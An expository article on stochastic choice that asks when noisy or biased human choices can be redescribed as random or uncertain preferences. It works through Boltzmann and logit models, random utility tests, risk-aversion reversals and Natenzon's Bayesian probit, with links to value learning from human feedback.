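# Whether human noise and bias can be modeled as preference uncertainty

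## The question and the terms it needs

People who face the same options twice often choose differently the second time, even when nothing that matters seems to have changed. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice because they describe it by the probability that a person picks each option from a given set. It makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do, for example when an economist estimates the demand for cars or a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. Some of the variation may be error, and some may be real change in what the person wants from day to day. The question is when an observer can redescribe inconsistent or mistaken choices as those of a rational person whose preferences vary or are unknown, without changing any predictions, and what the redescription loses.

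On each of 100 mornings, a person makes herself one cup of either tea or coffee. The same tea and coffee are always available, and the mornings are identical as far as anyone can see. She makes tea on 70 mornings and coffee on 30. What does she prefer?

### Accounts of the tea drinker

The obvious answer is that she prefers tea and the 30 cups of coffee are mistakes. In economics, each drink has a utility for her, a number that is higher the more she prefers the drink. On this account, her utilities stay fixed, and tea's is higher than coffee's. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) class this account as bounded rationality and illustrate it with the drift diffusion model from psychology. In that model, a person adds up noisy evidence about two options over time and chooses whichever option's total first crosses a threshold. The evidence favors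 the better option on average, but noise can make the worse option's total cross first. This happens more often the closer the two utilities are.

But her tastes might vary, so that coffee was the right drink on every morning she drank it. Economists describe such a person with a random utility model, in which her utilities are drawn anew each morning from a fixed distribution and she picks the option with the highest utility. If tea has the highest utility in 70% of the draws, she will drink tea on about 70 mornings in 100. Mood, information and social situation are the usual explanations for why the utilities change, according to Agranov and Ortoleva.

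A person may also not know what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film viewer who explores a range of genres before discovering that thrillers suit them best. The viewer's utilities stay fixed, but the viewer chooses based on a changing estimate of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, describe a similar but distinct case, the experimenter, who knows her favourite but still tries something else now and then.

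Or she may mix the two drinks on purpose, to hedge or to avoid regret. Suppose she judges drinks by how alert she will be at ten o'clock and how well she will sleep that night. Coffee does well by the first standard and badly by the second, and tea does the reverse. If she cares most about whichever standard is met less well, a mixture can suit her better than always having the same drink. In that case she has chosen the 70:30 split itself, and neither the coffees nor the teas are errors.

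Ok and Tserenjigmid add two plainer possibilities. She may be indifferent between the drinks and break the tie by some habit that favours tea, or she may be unable to compare them. Here judgement has to do some work that the tally cannot. In one of their examples a person picks one option over another 99 times in 100. Formally that fits indifference with a very lopsided way of breaking ties, but they find it more plausible that the person strictly prefers the favourite, and that the rare exceptions come from "mistakes or changing moods". (Mistakes and changing moods are of course two different accounts, and the example leaves both standing.)

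If 100 people are observed on one morning and 70 of them make tea, the numbers are the same as for the 100 mornings, yet each of these people might drink the same thing every day for life. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) separates two sources of randomness in choice data: differences between people and variation in the same person's choices. A data set with only one answer from each person does not show how much of its variation comes from either source.

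### Three senses of "preference uncertainty"

Several of these accounts involve uncertainty about preferences, but they put it in different places. The phrase has at least three senses:

1. *Varying preferences*: the chooser's utilities differ from one occasion to the next, and each choice is best for the utilities of that moment.
2. *Uncertainty about one's own preferences*: the chooser has fixed utilities, does not know them exactly, and chooses on an estimate.
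3. *Observer's uncertainty*: the chooser's utilities are fixed, and the person or system watching does not know them.

Observer's uncertainty does not require the chooser to be random. Suppose the tea drinker has coffee after every bad night and tea after every good one. A flatmate who never hears how she slept sees only a 70:30 split. On this reading of choice probabilities, the choice is deterministic and the modeller has only partial information about it. Ok and Tserenjigmid trace this reading to the economist Charles Manski and say that many economists favour it.

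Economists who study decisions over time depend on the same idea, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. In the standard mathematical model of such decisions, one action is almost always strictly the best in any given situation, so a perfect optimizer has no reason to randomize. But real behaviour nearly always looks random. Researchers reconcile the model with this behaviour by assuming that the optimizer sees part of the situation that the researchers do not.

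The same case can fit more than one sense. The flatmate could equally describe a bad night as a change of taste, which would turn observer's uncertainty into varying preferences without changing the arithmetic. In other settings, the distinction is clear. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a formal model of a robot helping a human, involves only observer's uncertainty. The human and the robot play a game in which both receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a fixed parameter that only the human observes, and the robot starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each value the parameter might have. The human's preferences do not vary, and the human has no doubt about them.

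Distinguishing these senses matters because a claim that holds for one often fails for another. The robot in that game may be able to narrow its prior by observing more of the human's behaviour. If preferences vary, observation has a limit, because even someone who knew the exact distribution of the tea drinker's utilities would not know what she will drink tomorrow. Similarly, one would expect experience to make the film viewer more consistent, but there is no reason to expect this of someone whose tastes change with her mood. The senses can also differ in the behaviour they allow. *Random Choice and Learning* (Natenzon, 2019) describes a chooser with stable preferences and imperfect information who can behave in ways that no random utility model allows.

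### Noise and bias

Noise is random variation in what a person chooses on identical occasions. The tea drinker is half asleep and occasionally picks up the wrong tin, whether she wants tea or coffee.

Bias is a departure from the chooser's own preferences that goes the same way each time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the Linda problem, a question from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

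This is a mistake about probability rather than preference, but it becomes a bias in the sense used here when a choice depends on it. When people can win the same prize by betting on either description, those who bet on the feminist bank teller choose the smaller chance of winning, which is not what they want. Horter and colleagues give a similar medical case, in which a physician fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure.

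More data averages out noise but does not reduce bias. Bias can also produce consistent choices. If the coffee tin is at the front of the shelf and the tea drinker, still half asleep, always takes whatever is at the front, she will drink coffee on 100 mornings out of 100 and appear to have a firm preference for it. To identify this as a bias, an observer has to distinguish what she prefers from what she does, and the impossibility results on learning values show how little her choices alone can help with that.

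Heterogeneity means stable differences in preference between people whose choices an observer pools. It is distinct from both noise and bias. If 70 of 100 people make tea and 30 make coffee, each person may have made the drink they prefer, with no random slips or systematic mistakes. A researcher who treated the 100 people as one noisy tea lover would then wrongly count the 30 coffees as errors.

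### Boltzmann rationality

Most AI research on learning from human choices describes the chooser with a single formula, named after the Boltzmann distribution in physics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility times a number β:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here $U(c)$ is the utility of option $c$ (or its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain), and the sum runs over all the options on offer. Give tea a utility of 2 and coffee a utility of 1, and set β to 0.85. The probability of tea is then

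$$P(\text{tea}) = \frac{e^{0.85 \times 2}}{e^{0.85 \times 2} + e^{0.85 \times 1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.85}} \approx 0.70$$

which is the tea drinker's record. The number β is the rationality parameter, and it sets how reliably she picks the better drink. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note, moving β from zero to infinity takes the chooser from completely random choice to choosing the best option every time. When there are only two options, the formula is also known as the Bradley-Terry model.

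The formula doesn't explain why she drinks coffee on 30 mornings. It can be read as describing error, but economists also derive it from utilities that vary at random. AI researchers usually read it as error, and Horter and colleagues point out that using a fixed β amounts to assuming that people depart from their preferences through uniform noise, with no systematic bias. For any β above zero, the better of two options gets more than half of the choices, so no positive β fits a person who reliably picks the worse one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the model because real people do depart from the optimum systematically.

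### Learning what people want from what they do

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from what they choose or do. To describe such systems, machine learning has its own vocabulary. A reward function is the numerical statement of what an agent wants, and it plays the part of utility. In chess, Rawat and Rust note, it is simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The tea drinker's policy is tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3. (Economists generally use "policy" for what governments do.)

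Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that yields a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Barnes and colleagues applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips, using people's routes to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then used the result to recommend better routes. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

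Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a central method for making language models follow human preferences, uses comparisons instead of trips. People see two answers to the same question and say which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of asking who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers the second answer. Developers use many such judgments to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, usually assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Liu and colleagues describe the judgments as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, so several of the accounts of the tea drinker may apply to the same data set.

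Inferring a reward function can help a system act in situations where it has not seen people decide. A system that only copies people's decisions doesn't need to assume that those decisions were good. But a copy of the tea drinker makes coffee on 30 mornings in 100, whatever the reason for it, and has little evidence of what to do when the kitchen changes. Economists face the same difficulty. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its past offers little evidence of how people would behave under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust describe, used Danish car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate what they want, and then computed what they would do under other taxes.

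To go beyond copying people's choices and infer what they want, a system must assume how wants produce choices. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) calls this assumed link the behavioural model. A driver who takes the longer of two roads may like the view, dislike motorways, or have missed her turn, and the record of the trip could be the same in every case. A system that assumes drivers mostly do what they want will infer that she prefers the longer road, while one that allows for missed turns may not draw that conclusion.

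A method that weakens the assumption that people choose well still needs some assumption about how they choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to infer the preferences of people who, like the film viewer, are still learning what to do. In one of their models the chooser follows the Boltzmann formula, but with an estimated reward in place of the true one, and they also have to assume that the estimate approaches the true reward at a certain rate. The assumption about how people choose matters most when the system is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. For this reason, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, urged people working on inverse reinforcement learning to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes. A machine meant to improve on the tea drinker's own choices needs some assumption about whether the 30 cups of coffee were mistakes.

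## When noisy choice equals random utility: the theorems

If the tea drinker follows the Boltzmann formula, we can't tell from any record of her choices whether she has fixed tastes and slips at random or has changing tastes and never slips. Both can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, whatever set of drinks she chooses from.

### From random shocks to the Boltzmann formula

Give each option $i$ a fixed utility $U_i$. Each morning, chance adds a shock $\varepsilon_i$ to $\beta U_i$, and she takes the option with the highest total. The shocks are independent of one another, and each follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel shock falls below $z$ is

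$$F(z) = \exp(-e^{-z})$$

and its density, the slope of that function, is $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$.

Suppose option $i$ draws the shock $z$. It beats option $j$ if $j$'s shock is below $z + \beta(U_i - U_j)$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-z}e^{\beta(U_j - U_i)})$. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that $i$ beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. To cover every value that $z$ might take, multiply the product by the density of $z$ and integrate. The density already contains the factor $\exp(-e^{-z})$, which is the term that $j = i$ would contribute, so the exponents combine into a sum over all the options:

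$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z}S)\,dz, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{\beta(U_j - U_i)}$$

Writing $t$ for $e^{-z}$ makes the integral easy:

$$P(i) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-St}\,dt = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{e^{\beta U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta U_j}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula, and the match is exact.

The derivation holds whatever the shocks are. They may be errors, in which case $U_i$ is how much the tea drinker wants drink $i$, and all 30 coffees are mistakes she made by misjudging it. They may also be moods. Dividing every total by β does not change which is highest, so her actual utility for drink $i$ on a given morning could be $U_i + \varepsilon_i/\beta$. She would then always get the drink she wants, and none of the coffees would be mistakes.

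Choice data also can't determine the size of the utilities, because β and $U$ enter the formula only as a product. Utilities of 2 and 1 with a β of 0.85 give tea on 70% of mornings, and so do utilities of 20 and 10 with a β of 0.085. If a second person drinks tea on 95% of mornings, we can't tell from her choices whether she cares more about the difference or slips less often. Researchers commonly set β to 1 and estimate the rest, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* (logit is the economists' name for the Boltzmann formula). He adds that β exists even though the data do not determine it, and that this matters when applying the model in a specific context.

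### Psychologists' noise and economists' tastes

The formula's history includes both readings. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled each option's momentary effect on a person's mind as a random variable and assumed that the person chooses the option with the larger effect. In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, derived the Boltzmann formula without mentioning shocks, from the axiom that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. The formula obeys this axiom because dividing $P(\text{tea})$ by $P(\text{coffee})$ cancels the denominator and leaves a ratio that depends only on the utilities of tea and coffee.

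*Logit* (2009), a chapter of Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice, describes how the two approaches were connected. The economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axiom is consistent with utility maximization. A. A. J. Marley then showed that Gumbel shocks produce the formula, and in 1974 Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that if independent, identically distributed shocks produce the formula, they must be Gumbel. McFadden, who made the model a practical tool for economists, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. But he was thinking about variation in tastes, whereas Thurstone had modeled variation in perception. As the price of an option rises, people switch away from it at different prices, and the spread of those prices gives the choice probabilities.

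Luce's axiom is stronger than it looks. Suppose the tea drinker buys a second tin of the same tea, and the tins differ only in colour. The axiom keeps each tea at 7 to 3 against coffee, so the three shares must be 7:7:3. This implies that the second tin alone raises her tea drinking from 70% of mornings to 82%. If her mood decides between tea and coffee, she would still drink tea on 70% of mornings. Those choices fit a random utility model in which the shocks to the two teas are correlated. Boltzmann choice is therefore only one kind of random utility, and choices that violate its formula may still fit another kind.

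### The general test

In a random utility model, what a person picks on a given occasion depends only on the order of the utilities. Any such model is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings of the options, as Saito (2019) shows in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*. Three options have six possible rankings, so choice data on three options fit some random utility model, with any distribution of utilities allowed, if there are probabilities for the six rankings that reproduce the data.

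H. D. Block and Marschak found quantities that settle this. Write $P(A\,|\,AB)$ for the probability of choosing A from the set of A and B. With three options in all, the Block-Marschak polynomials for A are

$$
\begin{aligned}
K(ABC, A) &= P(A\,|\,ABC) \\
K(AB, A) &= P(A\,|\,AB) - P(A\,|\,ABC) \\
K(AC, A) &= P(A\,|\,AC) - P(A\,|\,ABC) \\
K(A, A) &= 1 - P(A\,|\,AB) - P(A\,|\,AC) + P(A\,|\,ABC)
\end{aligned}
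$$

and B and C have four each of the same form. In general, for an option $x$ in a set $D$,

$$K(D, x) = \sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E \setminus D|}\, P(x\,|\,E)$$

where the sum runs over $D$ and every larger set that contains it, with a minus sign whenever the larger set has an odd number of extra options.

If a random utility model produced the data, each polynomial is the probability of a particular kind of ranking, so none can be negative. $K(D, x)$ is the probability that $x$ ranks below everything outside $D$ and above everything else inside it. For example, $K(AB, A)$ is the probability of the ranking C, A, B. $P(A\,|\,AB)$ is the share of mornings on which A ranks above B, and subtracting $P(A\,|\,ABC)$ removes those on which A also ranks above C. $K(ABC, A)$ is the probability that A ranks first, and $K(A, A)$ is the probability that it ranks last.

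Block and Marschak proved this much in 1960. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the harder direction, that some random utility model fits the data if no polynomial is negative. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik later found the same result without knowing of Falmagne's, which had appeared in mathematical psychology, not economics.

With three options the harder direction is easy to check. Each of the six polynomials for a set of two, such as $K(AB, A)$, belongs to exactly one ranking, so give each ranking its polynomial as its probability. The six add up to 1. The two rankings with A on top receive

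$$[P(B\,|\,BC) - P(B\,|\,ABC)] + [P(C\,|\,BC) - P(C\,|\,ABC)] = 1 - P(B\,|\,ABC) - P(C\,|\,ABC)$$

which is $P(A\,|\,ABC)$, as it should be. Adding the ranking C, A, B gives the probability that A ranks above B, and the sum is $P(A\,|\,AB)$. The other options work the same way.

Requiring these six polynomials to be nonnegative is equivalent to regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. For example, $K(AB, A)$ is nonnegative exactly when the probability of choosing A is no higher with B and C available than with B alone.

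Suppose people choose A over B 50% of the time, but choose A 60% of the time once a decoy, D, joins the set. The polynomial for A in the set of A and B is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, so the ranking D, A, B would need a probability of −10%. No distribution of utilities can produce this pattern, because whenever A is the best of the three it is also better than B, so people would have to prefer A to B at least 60% of the time. Experiments with decoys have found patterns of this kind.

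With four or more options, regularity no longer guarantees random utility. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) gives an example in which a shop always stocks the same products but changes which ones carry a label such as "best-seller". Product a sells to 70% of shoppers when nothing has a label, to 45% when either b or c has one, and to 10% when both do. Its share falls with each label on a rival, but it falls too far when both have one. If each shopper buys whatever has the highest utility for her, and a label on b or c alone takes away 25% of shoppers, then both labels together can take away at most 50%, and at least 20% should still buy a. The same arithmetic applies when a shop adds b and c to the shelf instead of labelling them. The polynomial is then 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10, although every single addition obeys regularity.

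The test also needs a lot of data, because it requires the probability of every choice from every set. With ten options, there are 1,013 sets of two or more and 5,120 polynomials.

### Choices between pairs

Experimenters often offer only two options at a time. Regularity then has nothing to compare, and a different condition takes over. For any three options, a random utility model requires the triangle inequality:

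$$P(A\,|\,AB) + P(B\,|\,BC) - P(A\,|\,AC) \le 1$$

This holds because the ranking in each draw is transitive, so whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, each ranking fails in 10% of draws, so at least one fails in at most 20%. They must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, and no random utility model fits.

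Noise around fixed preferences can fit this pattern, however. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes a person who always prefers A to B and B to C, but makes more errors between A and C because they are hard to compare. A and C might be two health insurance plans that differ in price, doctors and coverage. She still chooses the better option more than half the time in every pair, as she must if her errors are noise. With one β for every pair, the formula would predict that she chooses A over C about 99% of the time. If the noise can differ from pair to pair, a noisy chooser with fixed preferences can produce choice patterns that no chooser with varying preferences can.

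The reverse also happens. Change the three probabilities to 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The choices now go in a circle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. No fixed ranking with errors can account for this if the better option must win most of the time. But the left side of the triangle inequality is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the pattern passes, though only just. Three rankings, each with probability one third, produce it:

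- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A ranks above B in two of the three, B above C in two, and A above C in only one. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with moods in place of voters. For this reason, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends that psychologists stop treating circular majorities as evidence that a person's preferences are circular. (Experiments on transitivity have often relied on them.)

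Passing the test is a weak guarantee of rationality, though. A person who follows one of those three rankings each morning is consistent on any given morning, but she has no overall favourite that an adviser could recommend. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) ranks models of stochastic choice by rationality and finds that a random utility model may rank lowest if its utility functions conflict too much.

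Differences between people can have the same effect as moods. Si cites an experiment in which subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If we treat the subjects as one Boltzmann-rational person, the first two numbers imply that the third should be 88%, far above the actual 61%. But a population in which nobody ever errs fits all three numbers: 58% rank KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 23% rank fruit, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank fruit, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat, fruit, M&M's. So the failed prediction need not mean that people find KitKats and fruit snacks hard to compare.

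If choices between pairs of up to five options satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options, a random utility model fits them. With more than five options, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, five options require 20 triangle inequalities, while a complete test has 910 inequalities in all for six options, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight.

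### Trembles and dominance

A chooser who trembles picks uniformly at random with some small probability and otherwise takes her favourite option. The random picks are clearly mistakes, yet every tremble passes the general test.

Someone who always picks at random chooses A half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so $K(AB, A)$ is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. She behaves like a person who draws one of the six rankings at random each morning and follows it. If someone with the fixed ranking A, B, C trembles 6% of the time, picking at random, her choices are those of a person who holds that ranking on 95% of mornings and each of the other five on 1%. The argument works for any number of options, because mixing two patterns of choice mixes their polynomials in the same proportions, and a mixture of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows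 that the polynomials are all strictly positive exactly when every ranking has some probability, so trembles make them strictly positive by giving some probability to each ranking.

Noise can be redescribed as random utility because the theorem allows any ranking, including absurd ones. Suppose one lottery ticket pays $10 on heads and $8 on tails, and another pays $9 on heads and $7 on tails. The first ticket dominates the second because it pays more either way. Someone who trembles (chooses at random) 4% of the time will take the worse ticket 2% of the time. A random utility model can match her choices only if she wants less money 2% of the time. If every utility function in the model must rise with money, the model predicts that nobody ever takes the worse ticket, so a single such choice refutes it.

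People do take dominated gambles in experiments. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) fitted a model of varying preferences to the choices of 253 Danish adults. One gamble dominated the other in 4 of the 40 pairs, so they had to add a tremble to the model. Their estimate amounts to tossing a coin on about one choice in ten. Economists who rule out tastes that make no sense, such as a preference for dominated gambles, therefore have to treat some choices as errors rather than changes of taste.

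### Where the randomness enters

The theorems so far concern the choice probabilities of one person or one population. Economists also want to compare people and predict choices at new stakes, and both tasks depend on where randomness enters the utility function.

Apesteguia and Ballester consider a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, against a certain $5. They use a standard formula for the utility of $m$ dollars, known as constant relative risk aversion:

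$$u_\omega(m) = \frac{m^{1-\omega}}{1-\omega}$$

The parameter ω measures how much a person dislikes risk. (When ω is 1, the logarithm of $m$ replaces the formula.) A perfectly consistent person takes the gamble if her ω is below 0.19 and the $5 if it is above.

One way to make this person random is to add Gumbel noise to the expected utility of each option, which gives the Boltzmann formula. Another is to let ω itself vary from one occasion to the next around her usual level, so that she takes the gamble whenever the day's ω falls below 0.19. Apesteguia and Ballester call this a random parameter model. With β equal to 1, and a logistic distribution of the same scale for ω, the chances of taking the gamble are as follows:

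| Usual ω | Noise added to utilities | Randomness in ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

A person with an ω of 5 is much more averse to risk than one with an ω of 0.75. Yet with noise added to utilities, the model predicts that the more risk-averse person takes the gamble twice as often as the other. This happens because the utilities of different amounts of money get closer together as ω rises. The gap in utility between the $5 and the gamble is about 1.27 when ω is 0.75 and about 0.22 when ω is 5, but the noise stays the same size, so it outweighs the gap more often. A person's choices determine only the product of β and utility, so giving two people the same β assumes that their utilities share a common unit, which their choices don't establish.

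Both columns come from random utility models in the broad sense of Falmagne's theorem, so both would pass its test, but they differ in the distribution of utilities. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also distinguish a fixed expected utility function with a separate error for each lottery from an expected utility function that is itself random. With separate errors, a lottery and a slightly worse version of it receive unrelated errors, so the worse one sometimes wins. When ω varies, each draw is still a sensible attitude to risk.

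Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the same reversal eventually occurs for every pair of gambles that people rank differently depending on their risk aversion, as long as neither gamble dominates. The result holds for independent noise of any distribution, under both this utility formula and its main rival, constant absolute risk aversion. As a result, two different values of ω may fit the same choice probability, and estimates for very risk-averse people may be too low. In the Danish data, adding noise to utilities gave an average ω of 0.66, while letting ω vary gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse fifth of the subjects, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87, respectively.

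Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, replied that for some pairs of lotteries, a model can reasonably predict that an extremely risk-averse person will choose the riskier lottery more often than a moderately risk-averse person will. For example, one lottery might give an even chance of $10 or $20, while a riskier one replaces the $20 with an even chance of $15 or $25. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between them, and a moderately risk-averse person prefers the safer one. An extremely risk-averse person considers almost only the worst outcome, which is $10 in both, so she is nearly indifferent too. If people choose more consistently when their preferences are stronger, she should take the riskier lottery more often than the moderately risk-averse person.

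They therefore ask for less. The probability of the safe choice should rise with risk aversion only for pairs in which the strength of the preference, measured in money, rises too. This seems right to me as a standard, but it does not rescue the example of the $60 gamble. — 

Any choice between a certain amount and a gamble meets their condition. Keffert and Schweizer share the original worry about adding noise directly to expected utilities, but they defend a model that first converts each lottery into the certain sum the person would find equally good, and then adds noise to that sum. This model meets their standard for every pair the standard covers under constant absolute risk aversion, but only for choices between a gamble and a certain amount under constant relative risk aversion. They also reanalysed the Danish data and found that much of the distortion disappears when each person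 has her own noise level.

Reversals can still occur when each person has a separate noise level. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of Anne, who has an ω of 0.8 and little noise, and Bob, who has an ω of 0.3 and twice the variance. Given a choice between a certain $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the safe option 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When all the amounts triple, the model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob, so Anne appears less cautious than Bob even though she is more so. Sung and Wincelberg prove that under both standard utility formulas some pair of lotteries will always produce such a reversal, even if the noise differs between people and varies continuously from pair to pair.

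They propose changing the utility function. Reversals are unavoidable exactly when the curvature of the less risk-averse person's utility, divided by that of the more risk-averse person's, grows without limit. For Anne and Bob, this ratio is 0.375 times the square root of the payoff, so it has no upper limit. The ratio stays bounded for some other families of utility functions, including mixtures of two standard ones.

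Sung and Wincelberg leave random parameter models aside because these models have a different problem with such pairs. When two lotteries have the same average payoff but one is more spread out, every risk-averse utility function assigns the safer one a higher expected utility. If every possible value of ω implies risk aversion, the model predicts that Anne and Bob both choose the safe lottery every time. Researchers who want to allow other choices usually add a tremble.

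## Choosers who are unsure of their own preferences: the models

Every random utility model has a property called regularity, which means that adding an option can't increase the share of choices that go to an existing one. Observing such an increase rules out all of these models, but the chooser's preferences could still be fixed. Someone who is unsure how much she will like the options can learn about one from another, so a new option can change how much she expects to like an old one.

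Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, shows this with a list of rankings. A chooser who knows nothing about options A, B and C should regard all six rankings as equally likely. Suppose she can easily see that A is better than C, but cannot tell how B compares with either. Three rankings remain:

- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- B, A, C

A is the best option in two of the three, so she should take A. Without C, she had no reason to favour A over B.

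### The Bayesian probit

Natenzon turned this idea into a model of choice probabilities called the Bayesian probit. For example, the tea drinker might visit a foreign shop that sells an unfamiliar tea (A), an unfamiliar coffee (B) and a poorer tea from the same grower as A (C). She can smell each one before she buys.

Her true utilities $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ are fixed, but she does not know them. Her prior treats each utility as an independent draw from the same normal distribution, as if the shop had picked its drinks at random. The scale is arbitrary, so the prior can have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

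Smelling drink $i$ gives her a noisy signal:

$$X_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The errors are normal with variance $1/p$, where $p$ is the precision of her information. The errors for drinks $i$ and $j$ have a correlation $\sigma_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which represents how similar the drinks are. If she has a cold, she will misjudge both teas by about the same amount, so she can still tell which tea is better. But the cold may affect her judgement of coffee differently. Natenzon supports this assumption with research on perception. For example, people can more easily tell which of two triangles is larger when the triangles have similar shapes, for a given difference in area.

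She then combines the prior with all the signals by Bayes' rule. The means of her updated beliefs are

$$E[\mu \mid X] = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{p}\Sigma\right)^{-1} X$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations. She buys the drink with the highest mean.

If she simply bought the drink with the highest signal, she would be following Thurstone's model, which is a random utility model. Updating makes the difference, because her estimate of A now depends on the signal from C as well. With only two drinks, updating never changes which is ahead, and the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

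$$P(i\,|\,ij) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{p}\,(\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{2(1-\sigma_{ij})}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices between pairs therefore fit a random utility model, and an observer needs sets of three or more to tell the two kinds of chooser apart. The pairs do reveal her preferences, since she picks the better drink more than half the time. Circular majorities, which random utility models allow, cannot occur.

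To see the effect of C, suppose that $p$ is 1, the errors for the two teas are identical, and the error for the coffee is independent of them. A and B both have a true utility of 0, and C has a true utility of −1. When only A and B are on sale, she buys each half the time.

When C is there too, the signals from the teas always differ by exactly 1, and the formula gives

$$E[\mu_A \mid X] = \frac{X_A + 1}{3}, \qquad E[\mu_B \mid X] = \frac{X_B}{2}, \qquad E[\mu_C \mid X] = \frac{X_A - 2}{3}$$

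C always ranks below A, so she never buys it. She buys A when $2(X_A + 1)$ exceeds $3X_B$. Since $2X_A - 3X_B$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 13, this happens with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{13})$, or 71%. Adding C therefore raises A's share from 50% to 71%. If B's true utility is 0.3, adding C raises A's share from 42% to 62%, so she now buys A most of the time, although B is better and her preferences have not changed.

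The shopper's reasoning is sound only if C was picked at random. A shopkeeper who wants to sell A can stock C because it is worse, and a shopper who understood this would not think better of A for beating C. So the model can make decoy effects rational on average when options are random, but not when someone has designed the decoy, as can happen in a shop or a laboratory.

### The frogs

Natenzon tested the model on an experiment by the biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan. They played recorded-style male calls through loudspeakers to female túngara frogs and noted which speaker each frog approached. B beat A in direct comparison, but A beat B once an inferior call, C, was added. In some trials C came from the ceiling, where the frogs could hear it but not reach it. Lea and Ryan concluded that the frogs were irrational. The table gives the percentages choosing A, B and C, with the fits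 that Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, reports:

| Calls played | Frogs | Observed | Bayesian probit | Best random utility model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 118 | 37 / 63 / – | 37 / 63 / – | 48 / 52 / – |
| B, C | 90 | – / 69 / 31 | – / 69 / 31 | – / 69 / 31 |
| A, C | 90 | 84 / – / 16 | 84 / – / 16 | 83 / – / 17 |
| A, B, C | 40 | 55 / 28 / 17 | 57 / 26 / 17 | 48 / 35 / 17 |
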